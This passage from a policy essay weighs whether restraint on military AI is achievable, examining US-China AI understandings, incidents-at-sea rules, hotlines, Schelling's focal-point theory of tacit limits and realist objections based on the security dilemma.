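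| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | No |

The call to action was a general statement about using military AI responsibly. The Seoul blueprint was more specific, calling for appropriate human involvement in the use of AI and human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and some exchange of information about national oversight.

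Support fell as the texts became more demanding, which is evidence against the claim that rivals will accept promises where they refuse treaties. The texts may not be the only cause, since the American government had changed and delegates told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant. But the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but afraid of falling behind their adversaries. If ministers have that fear even about a non-binding list of principles, making commitments non-binding does not remove their main worry.

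### The understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China, which stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, have made more progress with each other, although their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went poorly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

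China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint in September 2024, but two months later Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was narrower than the blueprint, covering only that decision. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought it unwise to hand the decision to a machine, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so.

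Official talks on AI then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which is a different problem from restraining either country's armed forces. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) said the first round took place in September as part of trade consultations.

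When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. If an autonomous boat rammed a foreign warship, the incident might be a matter for the AI channel, the military one or both, and it would be better to settle that before a crisis.

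The governments also planned another round of the dialogue, "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). It is unclear whether this round took place. Neither Bessent's reported remarks on Shenzhen nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentions it or a signed military memorandum.

The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November is the first to extend to conventional forces, if Bessent's account is right. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. A narrower version, from the same interview, covers only the launch of a "major military operation". The first wording would require a person in every decision to strike, while the second would allow machines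 to choose the targets once a general had approved the campaign.

The Chinese account does not settle the matter, because it does not mention military AI or any agreement about it. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The phrase was not new, since Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, links it to Xi's talks with Trump in September. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents the two leaders as taking contrasting positions in Shenzhen, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

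Official summaries leave things out, so China's silence about the promise is not a denial. But the Shenzhen understanding barely qualifies as a political commitment while only one of the two governments has described it. It is still unclear what counts as a major operation, what the human must do, and whether the rule covers cyberattacks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

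### Rules for ships with and without crews

Supporters can point to a much closer precedent. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union looked for ways to avoid starting a war by accident. They set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963. Meanwhile, their warships and aircraft shadowed and harassed each other at sea, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

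The agreement required captains to keep well clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail. Each government gave advance notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, and officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents.

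Such rules make behaviour easier to interpret. Without them, a ship that turns towards another and trains its guns on it might be attacking, practising or showing off. Once peaceful captains have agreed not to do this, the manoeuvre becomes a much better sign of danger and its absence a better sign of safety. The annual meetings also let each navy complain about a reckless captain without starting a public quarrel. Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), and Horowitz and Scharre cite its perceived success in reducing the risk of accidental escalation.

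The proposed autonomous incidents agreement would extend this approach to uncrewed ships and aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules of the road, which could settle who gives way and how a drone must respond to a warning. Other states could check whether a drone obeyed the rules by watching it, even though they could not read its code. The rules would have to be more exact than those in the 1972 agreement, which could leave "well clear" to a captain's judgement. Programmers would need a distance, or a formula that allowed for speed and visibility.

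Markings would show how autonomous a vehicle is, through paint, lights or a radio broadcast. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, but a vehicle's autonomy is invisible unless its owner reveals it, which gives the owner an opportunity to lie. A navy might mark a remotely piloted boat as fully autonomous so that others would keep their distance, or hide a boat's autonomy to avoid criticism. Even markings made in good faith could mislead if the boat switched between modes or if two navies understood "autonomous" differently.

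Notification would work through military officers. A government would tell its rival before sending autonomous vehicles into a disputed area, and the two sides could ask each other how the vehicles would behave. They could use a hotline to deal with incidents as they happened. Secrecy limits notification, because a navy will not announce a patrol meant to go unnoticed.

States could also keep autonomous vehicles out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone or the airspace around a civilian flight path. But both states often claim the areas where an accident would be most dangerous. A government that agreed to keep its drones away from a disputed reef might seem to be weakening its claim to it. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect such zones to work best where the parties already accept that the area is in dispute and have some military arrangements for it.

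A country could announce, without any agreement, that its drones will fire only if fired upon. If every country did the same and kept its word, nobody would have a reason to shoot first. But drones can mistakenly detect an attack. If this happened in one encounter out of 10,000, and two countries' drones met 20,000 times a year, they would start shooting about twice a year even though both countries had followed their announced policy. The countries would still need a channel through which officers can explain what happened and stop the shooting.

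### Promises that cost nothing

Sceptics object that a state can make these promises without meaning them. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Whether cheap talk can be believed depends on the game.

In the coordination game, a navy that plans to follow rule 1 wants the other navy to know it and has no reason to lie, because a misunderstanding would leave both with nothing. Promises are less credible in the assurance game, as Robert Aumann pointed out about games of this type in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). With the payoffs used earlier, even a state that intends to deploy gets 3 if its rival restrains itself and only 1 if its rival deploys. A state will therefore promise restraint whether or not it plans to keep the promise. The same is true in the prisoner's dilemma, where a liar gains even more.

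This favours the narrower measures. Promises about signals and rights of way should be credible, at least between navies that want to avoid collisions. A rival learns much less from a promise to limit the autonomy of useful weapons. The nuclear statement of 2024 was believable mainly because each side already had its own reasons to keep a human in charge. Horowitz and Scharre add that a state loses little if the other side cheats on such a pledge, since it would presumably sign only if the pledge already matched its own practice. They make an exception for a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Perimeter system, which reportedly could partly automate retaliation, was a response to that fear.

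The same reasoning applies to a hotline. Suppose that an autonomous boat belonging to state A fires on a ship belonging to state B, and B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A meant it. A calls to say that the software failed. If A would say this in any case, the call tells B nothing and the estimate stays at 60 per cent. Now suppose that A must back up its story by handing over the boat's records and recalling the rest of its fleet. An innocent A would always do this, and a guilty A would manage it only half the time. After hearing the explanation, B should put the chance of a deliberate attack at

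0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

If a state retaliates only when it thinks an attack was probably deliberate, a call that persuades it otherwise can prevent a battle. A communication channel is therefore most useful when the caller can send evidence or take a visible step that a deliberate attacker would prefer to avoid.

General declarations can still have some effect inside governments. For example, an official who wants another six months of testing can cite the Political Declaration to a commander who wants to deploy sooner. This effect would be hard to observe from outside. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that a state whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles may damage those principles as well as its own credibility.

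### Calls that nobody answered

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS, reviews the poor record of crisis communication between Washington and Beijing. Calls on the hotline between the capitals went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island in 2001. A separate link between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, longer than many crises would allow. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, or after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

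Written rules have not ended dangerous encounters between the United States and China. The two countries signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, but Horowitz and Scharre note that incidents continued. Stokes and Remler concede that China complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement.

The Hainan collision is especially damaging to the case for hotlines because it was the kind of event they are meant for: an apparent accident, with disputed blame and an urgent need to talk. Poor equipment cannot explain why calls went unanswered. Refusing a call is a way to show anger. American officials also recount that Chinese counterparts have compared such arrangements to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed, meaning that they make American patrols near China safer and so more frequent. A government that thinks the fear of an accident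 keeps its rival away has some reason to preserve that fear, so the two sides are no longer playing a pure coordination game.

Elmgren and Koh propose an AI incident channel meant to avoid this problem. They would place it in civilian agencies, because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. The agencies would use it routinely, so that a call would not in itself signal a crisis. They would share technical facts about malfunctions, theft and misuse, and leave out arguments over blame. States would use other channels to raise clearly hostile acts by the other state.

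The design might well survive a political dispute, but partly because it avoids the hardest cases. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property and demands an urgent large-scale response, which might exclude a single collision between drones. And when an autonomous weapon fires on a ship, the governments need to establish whether the act was hostile. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adapting the existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments see some value in them. That may be true, but sustaining regular meetings doesn't show that anyone will answer a call in an emergency.

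The number of incidents is also an imperfect test, because a measure can fail to prevent a clash and still keep it from becoming a war. India and China had several agreements on conduct along their disputed border, but deadly fighting still broke out there in 2020. The soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced the number of deaths.

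### What this view predicts

If these analysts are right, rivals will keep agreeing to talk, notify each other and avoid collisions, but they will refuse to limit weapons, and the number of autonomous weapons will keep growing. Progress will come fastest where neither side gains from confusion, so rules for drone ships should be easier to reach than a promise to keep people in charge of individual strikes. Commitments such as the Political Declaration will change training and testing in the states that endorse them but will do little to restrain other states.

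The clearest prediction is that after the first serious accident, two governments with agreed rules and a working channel should make contact within hours, exchange some evidence and accept that a malfunction was not deliberate. Governments without them should be more likely to assume that it was. The September agreements will be tested if an American or Chinese autonomous vehicle damages the other side's ship or aircraft. If Beijing or Washington does not answer the call, as happened in 1999 and 2001, the main problem will have been unwillingness to talk, which a new channel cannot fix.

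## The case for tacit coordination around obvious limits

Two governments that won't talk to each other can still watch each other's forces, and the economist Thomas Schelling thought that this might be enough for enemies to settle on a limit. Schelling (1980) set out the argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and took it further in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints much of the later book's chapter on limits in war.

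Enemies are rarely in total conflict. Each wants to win, but both lose if the war grows far beyond what they are fighting over. They may still be unable to negotiate, because each fears that an offer to talk will look like weakness, or because neither would trust the other to keep an agreement. Each must then choose a limit by guessing which one the other will choose, while the other does the same.

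Schelling compares states that try to coordinate without negotiating to a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each looks for a place so obvious that the other will also think of it and expect to meet there, even if another place would be more convenient. Such a place is called a focal point. In tacit coordination, a focal point largely takes the place of a treaty's negotiated text.

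### Why "no gas" is easier than "some gas"

Armies largely kept poison gas off the battlefields of the Second World War. Schelling asks what other rule they could have reached without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer. But "no gas" has only one version. Under the other rules, an army that saw its enemy use gas would have had to work out which rule the enemy was following, if any. A wrong guess might have ended the chance of any limit.

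The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. By the late 1950s engineers had made some of them small enough for ground troops to use, and many strategists concluded that a small nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery. Schelling accepted that the physical difference had become slight but rejected the conclusion. Nuclear weapons vary continuously in their yield, their targets and how armies deliver them, so people can ask of any line drawn among them why it isn't a little further on. A limit of ten weapons, to use the example in *Arms and Influence*, raises the question of why a side may not use eleven, and only a limit of zero avoids that problem.

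On this account, the boundary holds because each side expects the other to observe it, so restraint in one war affects the next. *Arms and Influence* treats the United States' decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea as the precedent for later restraint. A first use would weaken that expectation, whatever it achieved on the battlefield. Governments can also affect the boundary in peacetime. Schelling thought that talks on a nuclear test ban would strengthen it, and that a government wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could weaken it by moving earth with nuclear explosives until they seemed ordinary.

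Schelling's argument partly answers Rosert and Sauer's objection that an autonomous drone inflicts the same wounds as a remotely piloted one. If he is right, a limit on autonomy needs only a difference that both sides notice and expect each other to treat as important, even if the wounds are the same. Such a difference may be harder to find in software than in a nuclear explosion.

### What makes a limit stand out

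Schelling gives no single test for a focal limit, but the examples in the two books share several properties.

| Property | A limit that has it | A limit that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a difference in kind | No nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons above a certain yield |
| It is simple enough to infer from conduct | No gas | Gas only in defence and after a warning |
| It is conspicuous to both sides | A river | An unmarked line across similar hills |
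| It has precedent | A long-standing border | A line that nobody has observed before |
| It has no obvious stopping place just beyond it | The shore of an island | One of several parallel roads |

The last property explains why a limit can be stable even when one side would like to move it slightly. Troops who retreat to a river can expect the enemy to believe they will stand there. If they give up the river, the enemy has no reason to think they will stop at any particular field behind it. Because neither side knows where the next limit would be, each treats a small crossing as a large event, and the limit tends to fail all at once.

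It also matters whether both sides can cross the limit. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein's paper about a possible conflict between people and AI systems, draws this point from *Arms and Influence*. A navy without armed drones cannot answer a drone attack in kind. It has to respond with something else, such as a missile, and the two sides must then work out whether any limit remains.

The historical record gives the argument some support. Lamberth and Scharre find that armies at war have generally complied better with complete bans than with rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. They note as an exception that the United States and the Soviet Union complied with several treaties that had complicated rules on the number and type of weapons. Those treaties had only two parties and applied to production in peacetime, when simplicity mattered less because officials could meet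 to argue over definitions.

### What the experiments found

Schelling tested the idea on what he called an "unscientific sample of respondents". When asked to name heads or tails, with a prize for matching a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. When asked to meet a stranger in New York with no place or time arranged, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

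In one puzzle, two opposing commanders each wanted as much territory as possible but also to avoid a fight. Each had to draw a line on a map for the troops to occupy, and the troops would clash unless the lines matched. Of the 22 people on one side, 14 drew their line along the river on the map, as did 14 people on the other side. The other 15 people drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairings of opponents among them would have avoided a battle.

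People also coordinated when their interests differed, though less reliably. In another version of heads or tails, two matching heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and two tails paid the reverse. Most players still chose heads, including 16 of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players. If players had been paired at random, about three-quarters of pairs would have matched in the first version and about 58 per cent in the second, which is not far above the 50 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

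Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich examined that effect in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They asked people in Chicago to choose between the city's best-known skyscraper, the Sears Tower, and the much less famous AT&T Building. When matching on either building paid each player $100, 90 per cent picked the Sears Tower, enough for random pairs to match 82 per cent of the time. When matching on one building paid the first player $101 and the second $100, and matching on the other paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 52 per cent.

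A difference of one dollar should hardly have mattered. Suppose that a player gets *x* from a match on the less favourable option, gets *y* from a match on the other, and thinks that the partner will choose the less favourable option with probability *p*. Choosing it too is worthwhile when

*px* ≥ (1 − *p*)*y*, or *p* ≥ *y*/(*x* + *y*).

With payoffs of $100 and $101, *p* has to be only about 50.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they are equal. The extra dollar barely changed what players should do if they were confident about their partners. It seems to have weakened that confidence by giving each player a second thing to consider and imagine the partner considering.

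Andrea Isoni and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems* (2013). Each pair of players saw a table with discs worth money and a base for each player. They claimed discs without communicating. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything; otherwise, they kept what they claimed. The discs' positions didn't affect their value, but players tended to claim the ones nearest their own base. This helped them avoid clashes even when the obvious division was unequal, although conflict of interest still reduced their success.

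The tasks may explain some of the difference. Players can use nearness to decide who should have what, much as armies can use a river to decide which bank belongs to whom, but the name of a famous building gives neither player a reason to accept less. A limit that separates two forces might therefore hold up better under unequal burdens than a rule of conduct that both must follow.

None of these players was commanding an army, and most shared a culture with their partners. Schelling suspected that so many respondents chose Grand Central because they were in New Haven, whose trains arrive there. American and Chinese officers might agree that there was an obvious limit but have different limits in mind.

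### When a limit costs one army more

Almost any limit on military AI will burden one side more than the other. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike is harder on an army whose radio links fail under jamming, since its drones would have to hold fire whenever they lost contact. That army might prefer a rule confining autonomous drones to a certain area.

Suppose both armies would prefer following the same rule, whichever it is, to having no limit, and that following different rules would be worth nothing to either. If the approval rule is worth 2 to the disadvantaged army and the area rule 3, then by the formula above it should accept the approval rule if it is at least 60 per cent sure that its enemy will do the same. If the approval rule is worth only 1, the army needs to be at least 75 per cent sure, so a more unequal limit has to be more obvious for the disadvantaged army to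 accept it.

An unequal limit can still hold if it is the only obvious one. Schelling found that players often accepted an outcome that favoured their partner because they saw no other they could both agree on. A second reasonable proposal that suits the disadvantaged side slightly better can undermine the limit, because each army may then follow the rule it prefers and conclude that the other is cheating.

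A focal point can help two sides choose among limits they would both accept, but it can't make a bad bargain attractive. An army that expects to win with unrestricted drones and lose without them has no reason to observe a limit just because it is obvious.

### Restraint that invites restraint

A state can also propose a limit by following it. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later republished in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) suggests that a government might hold back, let its rival see this, and keep holding back only if the rival does something comparable. He argues that Washington and Moscow were already doing so. Their patrolling bombers kept to certain lines, and neither side jammed the other's military communications. Most of these understandings concerned what forces did with their weapons rather than how many they owned.

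The best example at the time was nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped by the end of 1958, while still negotiating a treaty. They had no inspections and no signed agreement, but each expected that if it resumed testing, the others would too. Schelling thought a complete halt far more durable than one in which each government chose which yields and altitudes to give up. The actual halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Two years later the three governments, which found it easier to agree on where to test than on how much, signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground.

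Schelling and Morton Halperin developed this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) calls the most important book on the subject. They used "arms control" for any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Such cooperation could be tacit and did not have to reduce the number of weapons.

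George Downs and David Rocke's 1987 article *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* defines the process more exactly. A state bargains tacitly when it tries to change another state's policy through its own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. Unlike coercion, the result depends on both sides choosing to cooperate. The rival also has to notice the behaviour. If intelligence agencies can count a country's drones only to within 10 per cent, they cannot detect a cut of 5 per cent, and the country gives up weapons without getting a response. Removing every drone of one type from one sea would be a clearer signal.

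The largest reciprocated withdrawal took place at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. Together the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without negotiating a treaty.

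The 1991 steps fit Schelling's theory in two ways, since the governments gave up whole categories of weapon and each made its move in a form the other could copy. But the process was not silent, because Bush explained it on television. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, as the military rivalry was fading and the failed coup in Moscow that August had given both governments reason to worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons. Nobody arranged inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises.

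Restraint on anti-satellite weapons lasted through a more hostile period. In 1960 Schelling wondered whether the two sides would develop a tradition of leaving each other's reconnaissance satellites alone, and they mostly did. The Soviet Union tested an interceptor from 1968 to 1982 and announced a conditional moratorium in 1983. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in September 1985, after which Congress barred further tests against objects in space for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 1988.

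Lamberth and Scharre class US and Soviet restraint on anti-satellite weapons as tacit, but law supported it. In their 1972 arms treaties, the two countries had promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance. Both also wanted to keep their own satellites, so they had little reason to start a war in space. Their restraint did not bind China, which destroyed a satellite in a test in 2007.

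### Two navies and an ambiguous shot

Suppose navies A and B patrol the same strait with armed drone boats. Neither has announced a rule, but each requires an officer's approval before a drone fires on a crewed ship. Each would rather keep this limit as long as the other does too.

Navy B sees navy A's drones approach, broadcast a warning and wait, but it cannot see A's officer. In a hundred encounters, the drones have sometimes fired on other drones but never on a crewed ship. B infers that A is treating crewed ships differently, and A infers the same about B. But a drone programmed never to attack a crewed ship would behave the same way. The navies therefore tacitly share only a limit on firing at crewed ships, and the human decision is each navy's private way of keeping it.

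One night a drone from A fires on one of B's patrol ships and damages its radar. Nobody is hurt. Perhaps A has abandoned the limit, or perhaps the software failed or an officer misread a screen. Before the shot, B thought there was a 10 per cent chance that A had quietly abandoned it. If A had done so, B would expect a shot like this in half of all months, and otherwise in one month out of 20. B should now put the chance that A has abandoned the limit at

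0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53.

If the next month passes without another shot, the estimate falls to about 37 per cent. If there is another shot, it rises to about 92 per cent. B therefore has a good reason to wait before abandoning its own limit.

But if B does nothing, A may conclude that B no longer cares about the limit. If B attacks a crewed ship, A may see this as the first deliberate breach, especially if A knows that its own shot was an accident. B could instead sink the drone that fired and continue to spare A's crews. *Arms and Influence* describes this habit of responding in kind, which lets the other side see what the response is for. A could then withdraw its other drones several miles for a month. B would see this, and A would lose some surveillance that a navy planning more attacks would want to keep.

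The limit holds in this example because both navies look for the same pattern and have time to do so. It would probably fail if B's drones returned fire automatically within seconds, or if B mistook A's withdrawal for preparation to attack.

### Misreading and denial

In August 1964 American destroyers reported a second North Vietnamese attack in three days in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, as a historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes and announced that the response would be "limited and fitting". *Arms and Influence* presents the strikes as a message well matched to the offence and designed above all for the enemy to read, but Hanoi was receiving a reply to an attack its navy had not made. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005), an American politics blog, argues more broadly that bombing campaigns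 intended to send messages usually fail, because the enemy may interpret them differently.

AI could make such messages harder to read. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that even a system's engineers may be unable to explain why it produced a result, which makes it hard for a rival to judge intent. To infer a limit from each other's conduct, both sides must also categorize that conduct in the same way, and Lonergan observes that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means. *Thomas Schelling and War as Bargaining and Coercion* objects more generally that Schelling's model presupposes a shared process for reaching agreements.

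Schelling recognised that informal signals are ambiguous, and doubted that a large defence bureaucracy could send a consistent one to a suspicious enemy. He proposed keeping limits crude, reasoning that a message with few possible meanings is harder to misread. This helps when the limit is a border or a type of weapon, but much less when it concerns how a machine reached a decision.

A government can also deny that it ever accepted a tacit limit. Its rivals have no text to cite, and a new minister or commander may not know the limit exists. Schelling concedes that such limits are insecure because nobody has even nominally promised to keep them. But denial does not always end restraint. In 1960 both superpowers often dismissed the idea that they could fight a serious war without nuclear weapons, yet Schelling expected each to refrain from using them as long as the other did. His argument is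 convincing where a breach would be catastrophic. When the breach is one more drone strike among thousands, a government that denies the limit may well be willing to break it.

Some governments might want a limit to stay unclear. Schelling imagines an air passenger who refuses to discuss where to meet after a parachute jump, so that a reckless companion will be more careful with the plane. A state that relies on its rival's fear of escalation has a similar reason to keep the rules vague, as the Chinese comparison of safety arrangements to seat belts suggests.

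### How explicit words help

Schelling did not think governments should stay silent. In one of the puzzles, two players had to choose the same letter from a list of five without knowing which letters paid the other well. One proposed R, and the organiser then cut off communication. Eight of the nine people who received the proposal chose R, although they had not agreed to it and knew it probably favoured the proposer. R was the only letter anyone had mentioned. In another puzzle, a mediator suggested how two people should divide some money and left without waiting for an answer. All 15 participants adopted the suggestion.

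Schelling concludes that one side can sometimes create a focal point on its own by making a proposal. Even if the other side rejects the proposal, the focal point may remain, because the rejection confirms that the other side has heard it. A counterproposal weakens the focal point more than a rejection does.

Treaties and declarations can help in the same way. *Arms and Influence* compares an existing convention to a standard-form contract, which spares the parties from bargaining over every term. Enemies who want a limit in the middle of a war can adopt the existing text or go without a limit. The 1925 ban on gas could serve this purpose even for governments that cared little about their legal duties, because it gave them a rule they could follow for as long as the enemy did.

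Formal and tacit restraint are partly complementary. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* notes that states rarely rely on purely tacit or purely formal negotiation. CNAS regards restraint without any formal agreement as rare. Schelling saw more tacit restraint, partly because he counted habits such as bomber patrol lines as well as limits on whole classes of weapon.

A treaty's text can also obscure a limit. Schelling asked pairs of people to divide a tax bill after telling them only their incomes, and most divided it in proportion to income. When the question also included family size and spending habits, most people in both income groups chose an even split. A treaty with many conditions on place, duration and type of target might similarly distract armies from the one limit they could have recognised without a treaty. Negotiators who want their rule to hold when communication breaks down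 have a reason to build the treaty around a simple prohibition, even if lawyers need the details.

The Shenzhen understanding could become a focal point even though China has not confirmed Bessent's account, because Beijing has heard the proposal and has not publicly offered another. But Bessent has worded it in two ways, and an officer who wanted to follow it would not know which version the other side had in mind.

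### Where restraint should appear

If Schelling is right, armies will restrain their use of AI at lines they can recognise from each other's behaviour, and whether those lines are legally binding will matter little in itself. States outside a treaty should be about as likely to observe such a line as states inside it, provided their rivals can respond to a breach. Promises of "appropriate" human judgement should have little effect on what forces do in a crisis, because neither side can tell from the other's behaviour where appropriate judgement ends.

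The theory also predicts that restraint can fail in two ways. A clear limit should hold almost completely, then collapse quickly after a breach that both sides regard as deliberate. Without a clear limit, autonomy should increase in small steps that each seem too minor to provoke a response. The growing use of autonomous drones in current wars looks more like the second pattern. The theory would be less plausible if rival armies stopped for years at some intermediate degree of autonomy that nobody had named and neither could observe, or if they kept returning to a simple limit after deliberate breaches.

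## The case against relying on restraint

Critics of restraint make two separate claims. One is that limits on military AI will fail because states that fear each other won't give up useful weapons, and the other is that limits would do harm even if governments managed to impose them. A campaigner who would welcome a treaty may still expect the major powers to ignore it, while a military lawyer may think a treaty could work but would lead to more civilian deaths. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make both claims in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a think tank in Virginia. They argue that China would not keep to an agreement and that the United States would suffer for keeping to it.

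The claim that limits will fail draws mainly on realism, the theory that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will do it for them.

### Two variables in the security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still frighten each other into an arms race. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one.

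Suppose fifty cents of defence offsets each dollar a rival spends on attack. If the rival adds $100 million, a state can restore its safety with $50 million. If the rival then reacts in the same proportion, it adds $25 million, and the race dies out. If offsetting a dollar instead takes two dollars, each response is double the last. Offence also has the advantage when striking first works better than waiting, which makes a crisis more dangerous. When defensive postures can be told apart from offensive ones, a peaceful state can buy weapons that threaten nobody, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives some warning of its aims.

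Jervis combined the two variables into four worlds. The AI examples in the table are tentative.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous, because peaceful states behave like aggressors. *Long-range drone swarms* | A milder dilemma. *Short-range attack drones* |
| **Postures can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. *Networks that track missile submarines* | Doubly stable. *Fixed defences against drones* |

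A long-range drone swarm might destroy an air force on the ground, which gives its owner a reason to strike first, but the owner can plausibly call it a deterrent. Short-range drones can stop an armoured column cheaply, but they can also support an advance. A network for finding missile submarines is a clearer sign of offensive intent because it threatens the weapons a rival keeps for retaliation, though navies also hunt submarines to protect shipping.

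It is uncertain whether military AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, notes that defenders can prepare the ground and exploit a machine's mistakes, and that fixed weapons are cheaper than mobile ones. Russia's Uran-9 ground robot performed badly in Syria, where it struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Better engineering would leave defenders fewer such weaknesses to exploit. Kallenborn also warns that sending machines instead of soldiers could make a war seem easier to start.

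Researchers also disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed nine arguments for each side and concluded that AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, expects defenders to gain more, because attacks require creative deception, which AI models are bad at. But that weakness may not last. Dodge and Hochberg cite a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI model to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of attacking about thirty organisations, although only about four intrusions succeeded.

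Realists have a stronger case on the other variable. Observers cannot tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it, and a software update could change its autonomy overnight. Showing a rival the software could expose military secrets. Military AI may also be hard to tell from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work identically. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce recognisable differences, such as distinct hardware for military systems. Such differences could show that a system was military, but not that it was defensive.

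Even mistaken beliefs can create a security dilemma. Before the First World War, European leaders thought attackers would win quickly, so they prepared to strike first. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defenders a large advantage. Some American officials now have similar expectations of AI. The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, headed its January AI strategy "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, a senior official, as saying "speed defines victory in the AI era".

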